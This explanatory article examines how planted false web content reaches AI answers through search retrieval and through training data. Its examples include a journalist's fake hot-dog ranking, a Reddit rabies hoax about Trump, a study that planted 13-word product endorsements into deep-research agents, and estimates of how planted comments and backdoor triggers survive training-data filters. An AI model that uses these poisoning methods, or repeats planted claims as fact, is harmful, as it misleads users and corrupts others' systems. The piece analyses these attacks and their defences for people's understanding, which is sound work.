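# Does planting false content on the public web make AI answers less accurate?

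## How can false content on the web end up in an AI answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini draw much of what they say from the public web, where anyone can publish. Some people post *planted falsehoods* there, which are false statements published so that an AI system will read them, or with the knowledge that one may. The broader term *data poisoning* means adding or altering data that a model learns from or reads, in order to change what it says or does.

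TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes protesters who hope to spoil commercial chatbots by planting false content. Its writer, Eric Hal Schwartz, warns that more bad information could amplify the mistakes people already complain about. He also points out that AI companies filter their data long before it reaches a model, so the poisoning may fail. He finds hospitals, banks and government agencies more worrying targets, because their systems often learn from narrower data with fewer checks.

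Both claims can be true if they concern different things. One may be about text that a system reads while answering and the other about text it learned from months earlier, or one may be about falsehoods that the system repeats and the other about falsehoods it invents. Otherwise they seem hard to reconcile, since text that a filter has removed cannot amplify anything.

Four groups plant content. States do it to spread propaganda. One example is Pravda, a network of hundreds of automated pro-Kremlin news sites, which Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* describes as written more for machines than for people. Sellers do it to get their products recommended. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* names RedRover, a company that advertises brand placements on the forum site Reddit as a way to change AI search results. Protesters do it to damage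 AI. They include the members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group linked to a hoax in which DuckDuckGo's AI search reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Journalists and researchers do it as a test. In Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026), a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

Fraudsters have adopted the sellers' methods. According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, the security firm Vigilance Security found criminals planting false customer-support numbers for chatbots to give users, in a campaign that affected at least 374 companies. Nobody has independently checked the firm's count.

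### How a model is built, and what search adds

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by picking a likely one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which developers set in two stages.

In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The procedure scores how well the predictions match the text and has no separate test for truth, so a false sentence changes the weights in the same way as a true one. In *post-training*, developers use example answers and feedback to turn the model into an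 assistant. Whatever the finished model learned from web pages is in its weights, with no separate copy of the pages to consult. The weights stay the same until the company trains the model again.

*AI search* retrieves web pages for each question. Google's guide for website owners describes the technique, called retrieval-augmented generation. Google's ranking systems pick relevant pages from its search index, and the model uses them to write an answer with links. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, work this way. The retrieved text is part of the model's input, alongside the question, and does not change the model's weights.

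### A false sentence on the search route

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He tells the story in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. His false claim to be the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism is a convenient example for tracing how false content can reach an AI answer.

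False content first has to get into a search index. Google uses a page in its AI features only if it has indexed the page and could show it in ordinary results with a snippet of text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asks site owners to admit its search crawler, a program that visits pages and collects their text. Germain owned his site, so he could admit any crawler he liked. Someone who plants text on a forum needs the forum's owner to admit the crawler, and the crawler has to collect the post before a moderator deletes it.

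Then somebody has to ask a question that leads to the page. ChatGPT searches automatically when a question might benefit from the web. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send more after seeing the first results. Google runs several related searches at once, which it calls query fan-out. For example, a question about a weedy lawn can trigger searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The extra queries give a planted page more chances to match, including on words the user never typed.

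The page also has to rank well. Google says that its AI features depend on the same ranking and spam-blocking systems as ordinary search, and that seeking inauthentic mentions around the web helps less than it might seem to. Germain's article got past the defences Google describes, which was easier because nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology reporters. That made the subject a *data void*, a subject with so few reliable pages, or none, that unreliable ones dominate the search results. Germain contrasts this with a question about Plato's main ideas, where a great many sources agree and AI answers tend to be good.

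Even in a data void, an AI answer can repeat one false page rather than another. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself at the top, but the AI answer kept naming Germain. Germain suspects that search engines gave his version more weight because of the combined effect of his website, his BBC article about the stunt and a few blog posts, even though he wrote in the BBC article that the claim was untrue.

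Finally, the model has to repeat the false content in its answer. Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking within 24 hours, though some of their answers added that it might be a joke. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat the ranking, according to a passage from Germain quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026).

### The same sentence on the training route

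False content has to pass through more steps to get into a model's weights. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) traced these steps in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by inserting text into stored copies of web pages and running it through the public tools used to build Dolma 3, an open collection of training text.

A crawler must collect the page, but it can be a different crawler from the one used for search. OpenAI's overview of its crawlers lists GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search. A site owner can allow one and block the other, so a page can be available to ChatGPT's search but not for training, or the reverse. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

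Software then reduces the page to plain text and discards menus and other boilerplate. Graf and colleagues found that text in automated adverts never reaches this step, because the stored page holds only an empty slot where a browser would load the advert. Readers' comments are generally part of the page itself, and most of the inserted ones survived this step. A sentence in the body of an article, like Germain's, should be at least as likely to survive.

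Next, the Dolma 3 tools filter out pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. One classifier removes text that does not look like English. Another scores quality, with a different passing score for each topic. These filters discard much of the web, but none of them checks facts. Quality classifiers usually learn from proxies for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value, so a well-written false page may well score higher than a poorly written accurate one. Commercial developers' crawlers and filters may work differently from the open ones.

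A false sentence that gets through is only a few words in a collection far too large for anyone to read, so a single mention may have no usable effect on the model. The collection would probably also contain the articles in which Germain and others explain that the contest was made up, and training on those would counteract the false claim. Post-training can weaken any effect that remains. When Graf and colleagues further trained small poisoned models on clean example answers, the planted preference shrank, and the larger of these models kept proportionally less of it.

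### Hours against months

In Daily Maverick's *We worried AI would make things up* (2026), Felix Norton, a South African marketer whose job is to get brands into AI answers, recalls announcing on LinkedIn, as a joke, that he was his country's leading expert in that field. Three days later, Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim and cited his post. Germain's result had taken less than a day.

Training is slower because a model's data stops at a cutoff date and the company releases the model some time later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for its flagship model, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model launched on 3 September, about four months after the cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for its counterpart model, lists training data up to June 2026 and a release on 1 September,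 a gap of two to three months. A sentence published in February therefore could not have reached the public through either model's weights before September. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the data for three earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, ends in January 2026, so they could have learned of Germain's title only by searching.

If the owner deletes a false page, or Google drops it from the index, later searches can't retrieve it. But a falsehood the model learned in training stays in its weights until the company retrains or replaces the model. Graf and colleagues warn that removing the effects of poisoned pretraining data may require training again from scratch.

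In the hot-dog case, the false claim almost certainly reached AI answers through search, also because it appeared there within a day. No company collects a page, trains a model on it and releases the model that quickly, although Schneier, a writer on computer security, put "training data" in the headline of his post on the case.

### Inventing a falsehood and repeating one

A *hallucination* is a false statement that the model produces itself, with no source that asserts it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, mentions the fake citations that have turned up in legal filings, which the model made up rather than copied from planted text. A *repeated falsehood* is a false statement that the model takes from text it was trained on or has just read. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's joke that someone had written about microscopic bees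 that power computers.

Shao counts both as hallucination, and so do many journalists. For example, Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls the rabies answer a hallucination, although the answer cited a false news article, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*.

The loose usage of "hallucination" combines two claims that need different evidence. To show that planted text makes misinformation worse, a researcher can ask a system about the planted subject, with and without giving it access to the false page, and count how often it repeats the false claim. Germain's stunt is a rough version of that test, but it doesn't show whether the same systems became more likely to make up, for example, a court case. To show that planted text makes *hallucination* worse, the researcher has to ask about subjects the planted text never mentioned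 and find that the system makes things up more often. This also requires a *matched control*, a model trained in the same way on true statements instead of false ones. Without it, the extra errors might come from the additional training itself rather than the false statements.

Web search can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. A model that can draw on web pages is less likely to make things up, and Shao accepts that web search can improve accuracy, but the model may also repeat falsehoods planted on those pages. A link does not show which kind of error has occurred, because, as Germain notes, AI answers sometimes cite a page on which the information does not appear, so someone has to open the page and check.

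### What poisoners are trying to do

Most people who plant false content want a model to assert a particular false claim, such as that a brand is the best or that a war is going well. Either route can serve this aim. Graf and colleagues describe this kind of attacker as using the model as a proxy to reach the model's users. In their experiments, the planted text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus.

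A second aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data but shows only when its input contains a rare phrase, called a *trigger*. Ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor because the tester would have to know the phrase. Attackers have to plant it through training, because fetching a page for one answer doesn't change the model.

News reports often confuse a backdoor with a false claim. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 tampered documents could create a backdoor in a language model. Centrum.cz presents this as showing that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model. That doesn't follow, because the backdoor relies on a rare phrase that appears in almost no other text, whereas a false claim about a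 well-known subject has to outweigh every page that states the truth.

The protesters TechRadar describes have the broader aim of making models worse at everything, so that people stop trusting them and companies hesitate to scrape other people's work. A backdoor would do little to achieve this, because users who never typed the trigger phrase would notice no change. A single false claim would also do little, however often a chatbot repeated it. The protesters would have to make answers worse on subjects their own text never mentions, and a hot-dog ranking appearing in a search summary is not evidence that anyone can do that.

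## Can one false page change what AI search tells people?

An AI search answer may depend on only one or two web pages. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies, links each answer to one or two sources, according to the company's help page. If one of them is false, the model may have no other text in its input that would reveal the error.

Systems that search more widely can still rely on a small set of pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions to three deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. The agents retrieved between 6 and 28 different pages per question on average. Sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of those pages, and some pages kept appearing when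 the researchers reworded a question. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question about which of two vacuum cleaners was better.

AI search seems to give little weight to who wrote a page. Zhang told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article from a government website almost the same. According to Hal Triedman, a co-author, many systems use a text's resemblance to the question as a stand-in for its accuracy. That favors pages about exactly what the user asked, whether or not they are true.

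In ordinary search, the user helps judge how reliable a source is. Someone who finds Thomas Germain's hot-dog page in a list of results can see that he ranked himself first and discount it. An AI answer may link to the page, but Germain told Scientific American that people click on such links less than they used to click on search results. For certain kinds of searches, he said, the traffic Google sends to other sites has fallen by as much as 70%. Lily Ray, the search-marketing specialist whose tip led to his test, thinks AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago, Futurism reports. She offers no measurements to support this.

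### How long the hot-dog ranking lasted

Germain's invented ranking, which AI Overviews, Gemini and ChatGPT had picked up within a day, persisted after the BBC published his account of the stunt. *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), an item about that account in The Donut newsletter, reported on 24 February that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. If Germain is right that the BBC article gave his claim more weight in search, the correction helped the false claim persist.

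At least one system did better. On 25 February, a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, described the article as deliberately fake and explained what Germain had done. This is one answer copied by an anonymous commenter, and we can't tell from it what Grok would have said before the BBC article appeared. But it suggests that a true page can correct an answer if the system retrieves it. Google's system could presumably have found the same BBC article that week, so publishing a correction is evidently not enough.

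Germain also planted a page about traffic police who are good at Hula-Hooping. While interviewing him for Scientific American, Kendra Pierre-Louis typed "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" into Google. The AI Overview described two officers Germain had made up: Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who used hoops to direct traffic, and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who could keep three hoops spinning.

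Both subjects were data voids, and hardly anyone asks about them. Google's data on searches for hot-dog-eating journalists is a flat line, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so almost nobody would have seen the false answer without looking for it.

Google made a similar point in 2024, when AI Overviews were presenting jokes as fact and advised one user to put glue in pizza sauce. Fortune (2024) quoted a Google spokesperson who called the examples "generally very uncommon queries" and said they did not represent most people's experience. That seems fair for questions about hot dogs and Hula-Hoops, but it is a weaker reply when sellers plant the false content, because they will pick questions that customers actually ask.

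### From a Reddit joke to a false death report

The rabies hoax was about one of the most written-about people in the world, so a shortage of pages on Trump can't explain it.

The rabies hoax began on r/poisonai, a Reddit protest group that had about 45,000 members according to Tom's Guide. Many of the group's posts mourned Vice President JD Vance as a victim of rabies. One post, quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, announced that Trump had died on 7 June 2026 after Vance infected him. In the story, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told Trump that a bite from Vance would give him superpowers. A site called WKNA49 ran the same story as a news report, citing "sources familiar with the situation". When somebody asked DuckDuckGo "When did Trump die of rabies?", its Search Assist answered that he had died on 7 June and repeated the invented details about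 Kennedy.

Accounts differ on which pages led to the false answer. The Western Journal's *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies* says there were so many Reddit posts that the algorithm picked up the story. Tom's Guide also says the answer came from Reddit. But according to the AI Incident Database, the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide calls WKNA an official news channel, while The Western Journal, relaying the report that broke the story, describes it as satirical.

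The citations suggest that the many Reddit posts mattered mostly because they gave WKNA a story to copy, and that a single page made to look like local news caused the rest of the effect. The citations don't prove this, because a system can read pages it doesn't cite.

The wording of the question probably mattered too, because it presupposed Trump's death and was only about the date. A huge number of pages showed Trump alive after 7 June, but few of them would have mentioned rabies, so a search on the question's words would tend to bring up the hoax and reports of real rabies deaths. In effect, the wording created a data void on a subject that journalists cover every day. The ABC report fits this explanation, because it was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump.

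The Western Journal reproduces a post on X saying that Brave's search AI also reported the deaths. Members of r/poisonai complained that other AI software kept describing Vance as alive, so the hoax seems to have failed on some systems. People share screenshots of successful hoaxes more readily than of failed ones, so we can't use this case to estimate how often such hoaxes succeed.

DuckDuckGo said on Reddit that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", that it had resolved the problem, and that it would update the feature to handle such situations better. The AI Incident Database dates the episode to 25 June. A day later, *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (Schurter, 2026) described it to Swiss readers as targeted sabotage meant to draw attention to AI's problems. Tom's Guide then found that the false answer had gone.

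None of these accounts gives the date the false answer first appeared, so it is uncertain how long it was up. It could have been up for more than two weeks if Search Assist picked up the WKNA49 article soon after 7 June. The case also doesn't show whether news reports debunking the hoax would have corrected the answer by themselves, because DuckDuckGo intervened first.

### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

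Zhang and colleagues chose subjects on which many real pages compete, such as Mexican restaurants near Austin, antivirus software and dating apps, and made up a product or business for each. They intercepted the search results on their way to the model and, whenever the system had retrieved a particular user-written page, added about 13 words praising the invented product or business. They changed nothing on the live web. When a system did not retrieve the chosen page, it received no planted text, and its report never named the invented product or business. The name could therefore only have come from the planted sentence.

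The three systems they attacked, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, are open research software. All three used Google search results and wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The results below come from altering a single page for each subject.

| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented product, out of all runs | Reports naming it, out of runs that retrieved the page |
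|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38–51% of reports, the range in the last column, which excludes runs in which the system never saw the planted text. Users don't know which pages a system will retrieve, so the middle column is a better guide to their risk. That risk is still high, since one planted sentence led between about a fifth and a third of reports to name something that does not exist. When the researchers altered three pages per subject instead of one, the share rose to 33–46%.

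In the Austin example, the report still recommended Matt's El Rancho, a real restaurant, but also called the fictitious Sol Azteca "highly recommended" for authentic Mexican food. Some reports went further, including one on dating apps for divorced men over 50 that put SilverPath, which the researchers had invented, at the top of its list.

The 13-word planted sentence made up around a third of what the model read from the Reddit page. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these systems send, so the systems saw only the short snippet shown with a search result, usually about 25 words. The researchers also put the sentence into the snippet themselves. Someone who posts a comment on Reddit can't choose which lines Google shows, and a comment deep in a long thread may never appear in a snippet.

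Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the test that largely meets this objection. They took full Reddit threads from an archive, added a passage of roughly 130 words to the end, and let each system process the text as usual. The passage made up at most 4% of what the systems retrieved. With three pages altered per subject, 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented product. The effect therefore also appears in a more realistic setting, though the added passage was about ten times as long as in the version that made the headlines.

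The attack's success varied widely by subject. Once the systems retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. The researchers suspect the model is less likely to accept claims about an unknown coin than about an unknown towing service. The attack was unworkable for weight-loss supplements because searches seldom returned the same user-written page twice. Each subject had only 11 to 33 questions, so these percentages are rough.

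The researchers did not attack OpenAI's or Google's products, because that would have meant publishing falsehoods on the live web, which they considered unethical. 404 Media, writing about an earlier draft, still presented the finding as applying to the AI agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. For these two companies, the researchers could only count the sources that their deep-research products cited in answer to the same 176 questions. User-written sites accounted for 623 of the 5,157 citations from Gemini Deep Research (12.1%), but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI's product.

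Google's product therefore looks more exposed than OpenAI's, at least to this kind of attack. An earlier study by Mochizuki and colleagues, which the Cornell paper cites, found that outsiders could easily modify between 7% and 30% of the sources that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited when they searched the web. Neither count measures how often a current commercial model would repeat a sentence planted on such a page.

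### Falsehoods that no other page denies

The Cornell results rule out the explanation that false pages changed the answers in the earlier cases only because the questions were leading, like the one about rabies, or because few honest pages answered them. The Cornell questions were ordinary, such as where to find the best brunch in Detroit, and many honest pages answered them.

But no page contradicted the planted claim. The many people who have written about Mexican food in Austin have no reason to write that Sol Azteca does not exist, so the report could add it to a list of real restaurants without conflicting with its other sources. Nothing contradicted Germain's hot-dog contest either before the BBC article came out, and the same was probably true of the rabies story while only jokers were writing about it. Answers that list several options are especially easy to corrupt this way, because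 the false entry doesn't have to displace a true one.

A harder test would plant a claim that other retrieved pages directly contradict, such as that a well-known restaurant has closed, and count how often AI answers repeat it. None of the three cases tested this. The nearest evidence is that AI Overviews kept repeating the false hot-dog ranking after the BBC article, while Grok apparently did not. One page can clearly add a falsehood to an AI answer, but it is much less clear whether one page can overturn a fact that many others report.

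All of these errors were repeated falsehoods, and none of the tests looked for invented ones.

### Sellers and the questions people really ask

Germain told Scientific American that he had found companies influencing AI answers about health and personal finance. In one case, an AI tool described a medical product using a fake study that a company had put online. In others, financial advice came from sponsored content. He also described research which found that when people ask ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, it cites a blog post in which a company ranks itself first in about 44% of cases. This figure shows how much room sellers have to influence answers, but it doesn't measure how many answers are wrong, because a company that ranks itself first may be biased without saying anything false.

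Reddit is the natural place for this kind of marketing. An industry analysis of more than four billion citations, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and the AI search engine Perplexity. Karin Du Chenne of Kantar, a market-research company, told AdNews that people on Reddit speak in normal human language and "that's what the machines love". Marketers advertise big gains from planting content on such sites, but offer only anecdotes and their own case studies as evidence.

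Fake posts have also affected the forums themselves. 404 Media reported that r/biohackers, a Reddit group about self-experimentation, banned discussion of peptides, substances that some people take as supplements, because sellers had overwhelmed it with fake posts. Its moderator also described a thread in which a seemingly ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After comments had built up, the user added a link to the app, "since people keep asking". The moderator believed the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and eventually deleted the thread.

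Zhang and colleagues tested supplements separately after hearing from moderators of supplement forums. They collected 460 questions based on real Reddit posts about supplements with little or no good evidence behind them, and planted praise for a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of the questions and named the compound in 10% of its reports. This is well below the rate for restaurants and dating apps. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of the supplement questions. The lower rate still matters because following advice about supplements could mean swallowing or injecting something.

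### Do the defences work?

In the Cornell attack, the researchers used real Google results and added their text only to pages that Google already ranked well, so search ranking was not an obstacle. A ranking system that scores whole pages offers little protection against one bad sentence on a popular page.

The simplest remedy is to ignore sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked the attack by making Co-STORM skip eight such sites. The reports' average quality score, given by another language model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the abstract says that skipping the sites degrades the reports. The system also used about 10 pages per question instead of 12 or 13. The researchers argue that their scores are poor at detecting what goes missing, such as first-hand experience. They may be right, since a forum is often the best place to learn how to cancel a broadband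 contract, but their numbers don't show it. Skipping these sites also would not have excluded Germain's personal website or WKNA49.

Software that looks for suspicious text did badly at finding the planted passages. The researchers tried three detectors that measure how predictable a passage is, which can catch the garbled text used in some older attacks. The detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more predictable than what people normally write on forums, so a filter for odd-looking text would have thrown out the real comments first.

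Checking the finished report worked no better. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so a poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on the same subject were to each other.

Another option is to have a language model check each retrieved snippet before using it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only user-written pages would increase a system's language model calls by 7% to 11%. They did not report how many planted sentences this would catch. The added calls seem few enough to make testing it well worthwhile, although a strict check would also discard honest comments that happen to recommend a product.

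Triedman told 404 Media that AI systems in effect rely on the volunteers who moderate Reddit and edit Wikipedia to decide what to trust. Reddit replied that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years and will ask accounts it suspects are automated to prove that a human runs them. It added that attempts to manipulate chatbots can backfire when users notice them.

It is not known how well moderation works against this kind of text. Zhang and colleagues did not test how long a planted comment would survive on Reddit. Zhang thinks moderators would struggle, because a planted restaurant tip looks just like a real one and they can hardly ban restaurant recommendations. Hoaxes can last a long time on Wikipedia, where one editor of the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade, until 2022.

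The remaining defence is to correct false answers after they appear. DuckDuckGo fixed the rabies answer after people publicised it. Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem he had exposed and were working on it. Such corrections depend on somebody noticing the error, and people may miss an invented supplement in a list of real ones, even though they notice a false report that the president is dead.

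Germain advises users to find the original source for anything that concerns their health or money. In the rabies case this would have been enough, because Search Assist linked to the WKNA49 article, where readers would have seen the claim that Trump let his vice president bite him in the hope of gaining superpowers.

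## How much planted text survives into training data?

Developers discard most of the web before they train a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the counts for Dolma 3, the collection whose filters Graf and colleagues tested. The institute started with everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had gathered up to the end of 2024.

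| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Pages as crawled | 252.6 |
| After the rule-based and English filters | 38.8 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 |
| After selection by topic and quality | 3.15 |

About one in 80 crawled documents reached the final mixture. Many of the others were duplicates, because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly.

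Removing duplicates limits how much text someone can plant by repeating it. If a network posts identical or nearly identical versions of an article on hundreds of sites, Dolma 3 keeps only one. The deduplication software also cuts long passages that recur across different pages, leaving at least one occurrence. But when several versions of a page differ only slightly, it keeps the one crawled last, so a version with a newly planted comment can replace older, clean ones.

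The developers then sort the remaining pages by topic and quality score, and train the model on some high-scoring pages more than once. The model would therefore also train more than once on any falsehood those pages contain.

### Following a planted comment through the filters

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a comment posted on someone else's web page is to end up in a training collection. They multiplied three numbers: the share of crawled pages that have comments, the share of planted comments that remain after software reduces the page to plain text, and the share of those pages that then pass the filters.

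The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. In the stored copies, they replaced real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words. After text extraction, 71.9% of the planted comments were still there. Of the pages that still had one, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of those scored high enough on quality. Overall, 5.5% of the pages that kept a planted comment through extraction passed all the filters.

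0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The number of pages an attacker has to try is the number of documents they want in the collection divided by this probability. Getting in 250 documents, which were enough to create a backdoor in the experiment by Anthropic and its partners, would take about 190,000 pages. Around 6,500 of these would have comments, about 4,600 planted comments would survive extraction, and roughly 250 would get through the filters. Graf and colleagues consider this many attempts well within the reach of automated commenting.

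The calculation probably makes planting text look easier than it is. The 3.4% includes all pages that show comments, whether or not a stranger can post there. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, the researchers found that only 84,429 (23%) accept comments without an account. If an attacker used only those, the probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of pages to try would rise above 800,000. But bots can also register accounts, so the true figure may lie between the two estimates.

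Moderation would further reduce the amount of planted text that survives. Each planted comment in the test replaced one that the site had already published, so moderators and spam filters could not stop it. The researchers actually posted comments only on private copies of WordPress, the publishing software behind 85% of the pages with comments. They avoided live websites because a test could do harm there.

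A commercial developer's choices could also raise the figure. Dolma 3 is a collection of English text, and its language filter discards six in ten of the pages that reach it. Without that filter, the probability would be about 0.33%, if the other filters treated the extra pages the same way. The 0.13% is therefore a rough estimate for one open pipeline, and the figure for the systems most people use could be several times higher or lower.

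Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. They take this to mean that comments could affect more of the training data than all of Wikipedia does. But the two percentages are shares of different totals. Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left after cleaning, 6.67 million out of 9.97 billion. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before cleaning, and an attacker would reach it only by commenting on every page in the crawl that has comments. It is more useful as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

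Adverts, a second possible route for planted text, appear in stored pages only as empty slots. Graf and colleagues also reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs each page's scripts, as some crawlers do. Most of the slots then filled, but 76% of all slots held adverts in separate frames, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the surrounding page. Another 6% contained text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two-thirds of that text was Google's suggested links, and the rest was stray code.

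The test left out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own pages. Software would extract the text of a sponsored article like that of any other article, so paying for one gives a seller a better chance of getting into the training data than buying a banner does.

### Why plausible lies get through

Dolma 3's quality classifier compares a page's wording with two sets of examples. The good examples include chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, while the bad ones are a sample of ordinary web text. A page of random characters does badly with both this classifier and the rule-based filters, but a false sentence can score as well as a true one.

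Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted the claim that California is larger than Texas. The true statement, that Texas is larger than California, uses the same words, so a classifier that works from words and short phrases has almost no way to tell them apart.

The classifier might even favour some planted text, because false claims written by a chatbot as clear answers to questions are much like the good examples. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier version of the collection, objects to the term "quality filter" and calls the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

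In Graf and colleagues' tests, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored almost 300 times the pass mark for its topic. The pass mark was extremely low, and the score covers the whole page, so it depends mostly on the article above the comment.

The researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived. The revisions did not significantly improve survival. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, not far below the 7.2% for the same kind of pages with their real comments. In most cases the filters keep or drop a page because of its other contents, which would explain why revising the comments helped so little.

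By the same logic, a short passage of gibberish under a long, well-written article might also get through. Pages that protesters fill entirely with nonsense are much easier to filter out.

### What happens when another model rewrites the page

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test this step, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter, planted text in them, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They used the four kinds of poison that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had studied, with 257 to 310 pages for each.

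Rewriting almost eliminated gibberish paired with a trigger phrase, which survived on 1.2% of pages, and planted text that repeated an instruction word for word, which survived on 1.0%. The substance of planted harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, but the trigger phrase survived on only 6.7%. Claims that one company or product was better than another kept their meaning on 65.3% of pages.

The rewriting model had instructions to paraphrase the text in good English but none to check facts, and a good paraphrase would have kept the claim. By contrast, random characters have no meaning to preserve, and a rare trigger phrase looks like a typing error.

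Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against backdoors. If a developer rewrote everything and only 1.2% of gibberish backdoors survived, an attacker would have to try about 16 million pages instead of 190,000. Rewriting offers much less protection against false claims, and could make a false claim more persuasive by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose.

The planted claims were mostly matters of preference, such as "pilots prefer Boeing to Airbus." A rewriting model may be more likely to correct or drop a claim like "Texas is smaller than California," which contradicts something it has learned, so the 65.3% figure may be too high for falsehoods about well-known facts. It seems a reasonable estimate for claims about an invented product that no other page mentions.

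### Attacks on sources that developers trust

A planter can also try to corrupt a source that developers already use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses that could allow this.

The first concerned collections of captioned images, many of which contain only captions and web addresses, so each user downloads the pictures afresh. If an address expires, anybody can buy it and put a different picture there. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections. They bought a few expired addresses for each of ten collections and, over six months, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although they served no false images. They also searched two collections for signs of earlier poisoning of this kind and found none.

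A later change of ownership cannot alter a text archive such as Common Crawl in this way, because the archive stores the pages themselves.

The second weakness did concern text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but training collections draw on periodic snapshots of the site. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even after volunteers correct the live article. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, and the researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were higher than the English one. They based these estimates on public records, without editing anything, and expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep any real attack well below these shares.

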